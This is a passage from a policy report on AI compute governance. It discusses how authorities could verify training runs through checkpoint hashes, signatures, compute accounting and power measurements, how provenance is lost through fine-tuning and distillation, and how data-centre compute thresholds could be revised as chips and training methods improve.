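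Developers already save regular checkpoints during a run, each a full copy of the parameters at that moment, so that they can resume after a hardware failure. They would also send each checkpoint's hash to the authority, which would record the time.

Afterwards, a verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. For each one, the developer supplies the first checkpoint and the data used to train from it to the second. The verifier repeats that part of the training and checks whether it produces the second checkpoint. The verifier then compares the last checkpoint with the model the developer released.

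Repeating only part of the run keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the intervals is false, and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and divides the run into 1,000 intervals. Re-running 20 of them, chosen at random, takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can do in about a month at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer misreported a tenth of the intervals, the verifier has an 88 per cent chance of detecting this. If it misreported only a hundredth, the chance is 18 per cent. Re-running can therefore confirm roughly how much computation went into a model, but it is a poor way to check that the developer never used a particular small set of data.

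The developer also has to keep the checkpoints. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, including the data that the training software needs to resume. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would then be 14 terabytes, and a thousand of them would be 14 petabytes. Storing that much data costs little compared with the run itself.

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to exploit that allowance. Jia and colleagues proposed a similar check called "proof of learning" in 2021, and within about a year other researchers had found ways to forge the proof with less computation than real training takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still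 lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem. The checks would also need computing clusters that both sides trust, so that a verifier could repeat the training without being able to steal the model.

A correct record of one training run isn't evidence that the developer did no others. Shavit therefore proposed that each chip save a hash of the parameters in its memory from time to time. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner which recorded run each hash belonged to. A hash without a matching run would be a sign of undeclared training. No AI chip appears to offer this hashing feature yet.

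*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to detect undeclared work without having to trust the chips. A verifier would hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. If asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method is meant for known data centres, so hidden ones would have to be found by other means.

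### Signing the record

Anyone can write a false record, so officials also need to know who vouches for a record. A digital signature partly solves this problem. The signer uses a secret key to sign the record, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it comes from the signer and hasn't changed since.

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing model files. A signature shows that a file is the one the publisher released, but not how the publisher made it.

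AIBoMGen, a prototype that researchers described in January 2026, produces a signed AI "bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a model. The platform that runs the training, rather than the developer, hashes the data, the finished model and details of the software, then signs the list. The developer can't alter the list afterwards without invalidating the signature. This would suit a cloud provider training a model for a customer, if the authority trusts the provider. It helps less when the developer owns the data centre, because the same company then makes the claim and signs it.

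A model can be tied to particular hardware and a particular time only if the secret key is inside the hardware, where the owner can't reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor could sign statements about the chip's work, and the processors in a cluster could combine their statements into one, such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP", so the developer wouldn't have to reveal the exact figure. The case would erase the key if anyone tried to open it.

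Nobody has built this at the scale of a frontier site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. So for most of the next decade, many of the chips in any country's register could not sign anything of this kind. The paper also notes that nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

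### Compute accounting

A developer could keep an honest, signed record of one model and secretly train a second one at the same site. Compute accounting is meant to detect this by checking whether all the work a site declares adds up to what its chips could have done.

Suppose a site has 20,000 H100s, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares the following:

| Item | Chips | Days | Million chip-hours |
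|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 20,000 | 30 | 14.40 |
| Main training run | 12,000 | 25 | 7.20 |
| Inference | 5,000 | 30 | 3.60 |
| Experiments and fine-tuning | 2,000 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Repairs and idle time | – | – | 1.20 |
| Unexplained remainder | – | – | 1.44 |

The remaining 1.44 million chip-hours are 10 per cent of the month's total. At 40 per cent utilisation, they are enough for 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two-fifths of the EU AI Act's threshold. If the same amount went unaccounted for every month, a developer could use it to train a model with 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An official would ask the operator for its fault logs and customer records for those hours. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips that nobody rented.

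The declared jobs need checking too, since an operator could hide other work inside them. According to its training record, the main run trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But 7.2 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation should have produced 2.1 × 10^25. Either the run achieved only 32 per cent utilisation, or the chips did something else for a fifth of the time. The difference is about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the unexplained remainder. The difference and the remainder together equal 84 per cent of the EU threshold in a single month.

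Published utilisation figures vary so much that 32 per cent wouldn't be suspicious in itself. A verifier could best settle the matter by repeating an interval of the run on the same chips and measuring its speed. The more general problem is predicting the utilisation and power draw of a given job on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

An electricity meter is less help here than one might expect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The energy that a chip uses for each operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values of the numbers. An operator can do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work:

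hidden work ≤ (spare energy from declared work + spare energy from overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the chips have left. Using measurements from A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the chips' capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. They don't claim that an operator could reach this limit in practice, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use did hide work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

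The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest restrictions they considered, which included a verifier who can re-run the declared work. If the same fraction applied to the 20,000 H100s above, it would still allow 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, enough to pass the EU threshold in under two months. Power readings are a weak check on how much work a chip is doing, though they may show the kind of work well.

### What an authority could use today

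An authority could use parts of each method in late 2026, but it couldn't rely on them to stop a determined government or a company that controls its own hardware.

| Method | Usable now | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Flagging likely training by a provider's customers | Reinforcement learning, very large clusters and operators that disguise their own work |
| Training records | Saving hashes of checkpoints, data and settings | Repeating parts of frontier runs and recognising forged records |
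| Signatures | Signatures by a developer or provider | Signatures by tamper-proof chips |
| Compute accounting | Comparing chip-hours with declared jobs | Measuring the FLOP actually used without trusting the operator |

Heim and colleagues give broadly similar ratings. They consider compute accounting feasible and detecting large training runs likely feasible, but in 2024 they thought a provider couldn't verify which data a customer had used without seeing that data or the code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also treats verifying training data as an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues think that operators could get around most technical methods until there is substantial progress, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation.

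Developers should start sending checkpoint hashes to an authority before anyone can repeat a frontier run. The hashes take up almost no space and reveal very little. If a developer also keeps the checkpoints and data, a verifier could check a 2027 model in 2030. Without hashes from the time of training, the verifier could not tell whether the developer had since rewritten its files.

### Copies, fine-tuning and distillation

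A complete provenance record would show which company trained a model, where and when it did so, and how much computation it used. Officials could check these details against the register, and if the model later caused harm, they would know whom to question and which site's logs to secure. Someone would still have to test the model itself to find out whether it was dangerous, since two training runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities.

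The record also gets harder to use once the model leaves the site. A hash identifies an exact copy, but it changes if someone rounds the parameters to save memory or alters a single one. A thief could do either in minutes. An investigator who has both the original and the altered copy can often still tell that they are related, because rounding and light fine-tuning leave most parameters close to their original values. But the investigator first has to obtain the copy, and someone who has stolen a model is unlikely to provide it.

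Fine-tuning usually takes so little computing that it can happen almost anywhere. If it takes 1 per cent of the computing used in the main training run, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 FLOP requires 10^24 FLOP, which 758 H100s could do in 19 days. Many useful changes need much less. Records at the site where the developer trained the original model do not cover fine-tuning done elsewhere.

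Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is even harder to trace. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six small models made by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own much larger model, R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 17 hours on 16 H100s. Even the draft treaty on halting AI development would leave that many chips unmonitored.

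DeepSeek announced what it had done, but a company could copy a rival's model in this way without saying so, by buying access and saving the answers. At the rival's data centre, this would look like ordinary inference for a paying customer. The rival might notice unusual patterns in the questions, but monitoring the chips would not reveal them.

Models like these have several origins, as do models that a developer trains across several sites or moves between sites after the main run and before reinforcement learning. A single "place of training" field would therefore be misleading. A separate entry for each stage of training would be better, giving the site, the dates, the FLOP, and the hashes of the model at the start and end. The end hash of each entry should match the start hash of the next, so that a missing stage would be visible. Each entry should also name any other model that produced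 a large part of the training data, although officials would mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them about that.

### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't expressly require developers to say where they trained a model. The technical documentation that Annex XI requires for general-purpose models includes the computation used in training, the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption and "other relevant details related to the training". An official could argue that the site is one of those details. Developers have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities only on request.

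The requirements are looser for companies that modify an existing model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating such a company as the new model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the Act's threshold. A company that used less than a third would normally not have to document the modified model as its provider.

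To connect models with sites, the EU could give each data centre a number in a register. Developers could then list the numbers of the sites they used in the documentation they already prepare, with the dates and FLOP for each site. The AI Office could compare a developer's figures with what the operators reported for the same months.

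## Revising the threshold as chips and training methods change

A capacity threshold starts to go out of date as soon as a government adopts it, for two reasons. Data centres keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more sites over time, many of them small by the standards of the day. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computation, so models that once needed a site above the threshold can be trained at sites below it. Raising the threshold would exclude the small sites, but it would also let developers train more powerful models below it.

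### Sites are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The estimate relies on only ten record-breaking sizes. When Epoch AI varied its data at random to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a longer doubling time of nine months from 2019 to 2025.

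The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, or 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the growth in computing capacity by the growth in power suggests that the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much arithmetic from each watt every year. A threshold set in megawatts would therefore cover new sites more slowly than one set in FLOP/s, which applies to physically smaller sites each year. A site with 16,200 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, needs about 13 megawatts with B200s. Two years of improvement at this rate would reduce that to about 6 megawatts, and satellite searches are unreliable for sites that small.

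A capacity of 16,200 H100-equivalents was about a sixth of the record in September 2024, when Colossus 1 had about 100,000. At the end of November 2026, it was about 1 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. It would be 0.4 per cent of the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach at the start of 2028.

Epoch AI's dated estimates for individual sites also show how quickly a register would grow. The threshold in the 2023 US executive order is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, five tracked sites were above that threshold at the end of 2024, 20 at the end of 2025 and 31 by the end of May 2026. These counts exclude Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI has since moved below the threshold. The 2024 count may be a little low because the records of some sites begin only in 2025, but that would not explain so large an increase.

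Writing a growth rate into the law would be a mistake. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. By the end of November, its estimate for Colossus 2 was 1,475,000. That almost exactly matches the record size implied by the seven-month trend, but is a third higher than the site-by-site forecast made in June.

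### The same ability needs less computation

Developers improve their training methods, model designs and data, so the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

computation needed = original computation ÷ g^t

and the site needed to do the work in the same time shrinks by the same factor. With a threefold improvement each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The site that could finish the run in 90 days shrinks from 16,200 H100-equivalents to about 1,800. After four years it is down to 200.

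The threefold figure is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. This is what each estimate would do to the original threshold:

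| Improvement each year | Source of the rate | Computation needed after two years | H100-equivalents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Halving every 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,900 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,800 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 |
| 5.3-fold | Halving every 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 580 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues compared published models, mostly from before 2024, on how well they predicted text. That leaves out most of the gains from training models to reason or use tools after the main training run. Amodei's guess is worth taking seriously because he can see his own company's unpublished methods, but he gave no data for it. The interval around the central estimate is wide because researchers have few models to compare, and those models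 differ in many ways at once.

The table's figures for the smaller sites may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the important innovations on small models and could reproduce only a fraction of the gains that earlier work had estimated. They concluded that most of the improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If they are right, the computation needed for a given ability has fallen more slowly for small developers than the averages suggest, and an official who uses the threefold rate is being cautious.

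Better training methods also weaken thresholds that are already low. The threshold of 12 million TPP in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is equivalent to 758 H100s. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a customer just below that threshold could train a model that would require about 6,800 H100s today.

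Growth in sites and growth in efficiency matter for different purposes, so they don't cancel out. A government that wants to know where the most capable models are made needs a threshold that rises as the largest sites grow. If it is worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it needs a threshold that falls as training a model with that ability takes less computing capacity. If it keeps a single fixed threshold, it will collect more reports it doesn't need and miss more of the training it cares about.

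### How many models will exceed the thresholds

Thresholds on models have a longer record of the same problem. According to Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 above that level in 2023 alone.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning projected how much computation the world would devote to AI each year and how much of it would go into training released models. They then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts for the end of each year, with 90 per cent intervals for 2028:

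| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar figure, about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its fast one. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The database misses many smaller models, so the forecasts for the lower thresholds are more likely to be too low than too high.

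Actual counts allow only a partial check of Kumar and Manning's estimates. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. This is almost exactly on the path between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Only two of the 33 models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 became the third that July. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 is 3 to 11, so the count had reached the lower bound with five months left in the year.

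There appears to be no comparable public count for 2026, and one would be hard to make because developers now publish so little about their training. Even in 2025, Epoch AI couldn't rule out 22 further models, though it thought they were below 10^25. It had to estimate many of the others from their test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The number of models in these forecasts does not translate directly into a number of sites, because one site can train several models a year. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. A site with 16,200 H100-equivalents can finish four 90-day runs a year, so nine such sites could train all 34 if each run were only just above the threshold. Together, the nine sites would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's present capacity. The 17 or so new models above 10^27 FLOP would need more capacity, but if each were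 only just above that level, about half of Colossus 2 could train them all in a year.

The number of reportable sites depends on how many chips exist and how their owners spread them out. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast by Romeo Dean that the world's stock of AI computing will grow 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents of September 2026 would become about 150 million two years later, and the maximum number of sites with 16,200 H100-equivalents each would rise from 1,850 to about 9,400. The real number of sites will be far lower, but it could well grow faster than the number of models. An authority that plans its staffing only from forecasts of the number of models may therefore receive more reports than it expected.

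### Is computation a good guide to risk?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed the assumption behind compute thresholds that computation indicates which models matter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold makes governments too confident that they can predict which abilities appear at which size.

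One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from Abu Dhabi. Much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed it. Based on their parameter counts and training data, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the Llama model, released seven months later, took about 7.2 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much.

A government could keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve, but in 2025 Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argued that this probably wouldn't be enough, because the training process itself was changing. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training computation. Developers have since added reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers.

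OpenAI's o1, probably based on GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess was that o1's extra training had used less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-4o's main run. Using the same amount of computation for additional ordinary training would have made almost no difference to the score.

A company that does only the second stage, reasoning training, is the worrying case for anyone monitoring data centres. It could download a published model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and add reasoning training worth a tenth of that. About 1,600 H100-equivalents could do this in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. In practice the company would need more, because chips work less efficiently while generating practice answers, but probably still far fewer than 16,200. However, Epoch AI also reported that computation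 for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That growth cannot last long, but if reasoning training becomes as large as the main run, frontier developers will need large sites for it too.

Some of the computation behind a model never appears in its official total. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, where another model's work in writing synthetic data was equivalent to about a quarter of the main run. Developers also train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning. The 2023 US order would have ignored both. (Distillation adds a further gap, since the student's total usually leaves out the teacher's training.)

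A model's abilities also depend on what it can use after training. It does better with a search engine, a programming environment or more time to think. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts, although these figures are illustrative, not measured. A site would need only about 160 H100-equivalents to do 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days.

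The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047, describes computation as the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but recommends combining it with others for most purposes. It also advises lawmakers to make it possible to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

### The case for a first filter

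Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They defend a threshold only as an initial filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look. That closer look, including tests of what a model can do, should decide which precautions the developer has to take. Computation suits the first step because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and they can measure it with little effort.

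Several critics hold nearly the same view. Ansari calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that can't form a regime on their own, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most computation. How many dangerous models fall below the threshold is still disputed. The number matters because those models won't get the closer assessment that can clear harmless models selected by mistake.

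The defence is stronger for sites in one respect, because a site's capacity includes the chips used to write synthetic data, train reward models or generate practice answers. A developer can't reduce the total by leaving out one of these stages. Capacity also includes the chips used for inference, and someone who wants thousands of copies of a model to work for hours on a hard problem needs a lot of them, even if training it took little compute.

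A data-centre capacity threshold is also weaker because an inspector can't find out whether a data centre is dangerous by examining the building, as an evaluator might by testing a model. The authority has to ask the operator who its customers are, ask the customers what they are training, and then have someone assess the result. Each step depends on an honest answer or on checks that are still immature. Using capacity as a first filter for sites is worthwhile only if the authority has the powers and staff for these later steps.

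Mistakes in setting data-centre and model thresholds also have different consequences. Filing an unnecessary form costs an operator much less than running unnecessary tests costs a model's developer. A powerful model that falls below a model threshold may still attract attention once people use it, but a small data centre that trains a model for private use may never be noticed. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore holds for sites that a developer needs for frontier training runs. Regardless of the threshold, it doesn't hold for abilities that have become cheap enough to produce almost anywhere.

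### Ways to revise the threshold

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to review it on a fixed schedule. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The EU AI Act sets no timetable for reviewing its threshold, which has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since 2024.

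A review loses accuracy between revisions. If it takes place once a year and the new rule needs another year to take effect, the old number will be two years out of date by the end. With a threefold annual improvement, that is a factor of nine. Officials can allow for this when they set the number:

threshold = computation of concern ÷ (utilisation × duration × g^t)

where t is the time until the next revision takes effect. For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and a revision after one year, this gives 5,400 H100-equivalents instead of 16,200. The law could contain the formula and leave the authority to publish the inputs and the result each year. Operators would then know what to expect, and an argument about the threshold would at least be an argument about a particular input.

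A threshold set relative to the largest sites needs no estimate of efficiency. Kumar and Manning project that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay at about 14 to 16 a year through 2028, which would suit an authority with a fixed staff. The equivalent threshold for data centres would be a tenth of the record capacity. In Epoch AI's June data, the number of sites above that line rose from about 20 to 27 in the first five months of 2026, while the number above the executive order's fixed threshold rose from about 20 to 31. So a relative threshold slows the growth in reports, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it stops the growth.

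A threshold set at a tenth of the largest site's capacity also rises very fast. A tenth of Colossus 2 is 147,500 H100-equivalents, and a developer with slightly less could perform 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, without officials receiving a report of the site. The threshold also depends on an uncertain figure for a single building, possibly in another country. When Epoch AI revised its estimate for Colossus 2 at the end of November, the threshold would have risen from about 111,000 to 147,500 within three days. A government that uses this method should set the threshold once a year, and could base it on the average of the five largest sites to make it less erratic.

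A capability trigger sets the threshold for sites according to what models can do. Suppose testers find that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can give serious help with a weapon. The authority would put that figure into the formula and get a threshold of 3,200 H100-equivalents for a 90-day run, before any allowance for further progress. The EU AI Act similarly lets the Commission place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the same "systemic risk" category as larger models if its capabilities are equivalent. A capability trigger is the only method that responds directly to what people are worried about, and it takes account of new training methods as well as better algorithms.

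Revising the threshold by testing models reduces warning time, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. The test results also depend on the tools and thinking time the testers allow, and setting the threshold requires knowing how much computation the developer used. If the developer conceals that figure or leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data, the new threshold will be wrong.

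A law can have two tiers. Sites in the upper tier would report their customers, links and planned additions, and could expect inspections. Sites in the lower tier would give only their location, operator, chips and a contact. This is close to one of Kumar and Manning's suggestions, that governments reduce the burden on less risky models while hiring more people to deal with the growing number.

The lower tier makes the rule more complicated and produces many forms from harmless sites, which officials can hardly check from outside. Its threshold also has to keep falling. To keep up with a threefold annual rate of change, a threshold of 5,400 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 1,800 after one year, 600 after two and 200 after three. The authority would be registering university departments long before the threshold fell that low.

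A lower tier therefore adds a few years before developers can reach any given ability at sites too small for the tier to cover. Those years may still be useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the developers with the most computing tend to discover a new ability first, because better methods help them too. A government that watches the largest sites closely could learn of a dangerous ability while only a few companies have it, and prepare defences before smaller sites can reproduce it.

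Of these methods, a two-tier scheme recalculated every year fits the problem best. The upper threshold can rise as the largest sites grow, and the lower one can fall as efficiency gains and test results warrant. An authority too small to run both tiers should keep the upper one, since a list of small sites is of little use if nobody follows up on it.

### Signs that a threshold is out of date

An authority doesn't have to wait for the yearly date if its own records show a problem.

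| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most reporting sites have no customer that trains large models | Threshold too low for its purpose | Raise the upper tier or shorten the form |
| Staff can't read one quarter's reports before the next arrive | Too many sites for the authority | The same, or hire more people |
| The largest site has more than 100 times the threshold | Reports no longer single out frontier sites | Raise the upper tier |
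| A model with abilities of concern could have been trained at a site below the threshold | Threshold too high | Lower the lower tier |
| Many sites are just below the threshold | Operators may be avoiding it | Check for shared customers and links |
| Developers change their usual number format, run length or training stages | The calculation uses old inputs | Recalculate both tiers |

By the third test, a threshold of 16,200 H100-equivalents is already nearly out of date for singling out frontier sites, because Colossus 2 has 91 times that capacity. The threshold still works as well as before for finding every site that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

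The fourth sign matters most, but it is also the hardest to see because few developers say how much computation they used. An authority that already receives training records can compare them with test results each time a developer releases a model. Without such records, it has to rely on outside estimates, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two could move the lower tier from 5,400 to 2,700 or 10,800.
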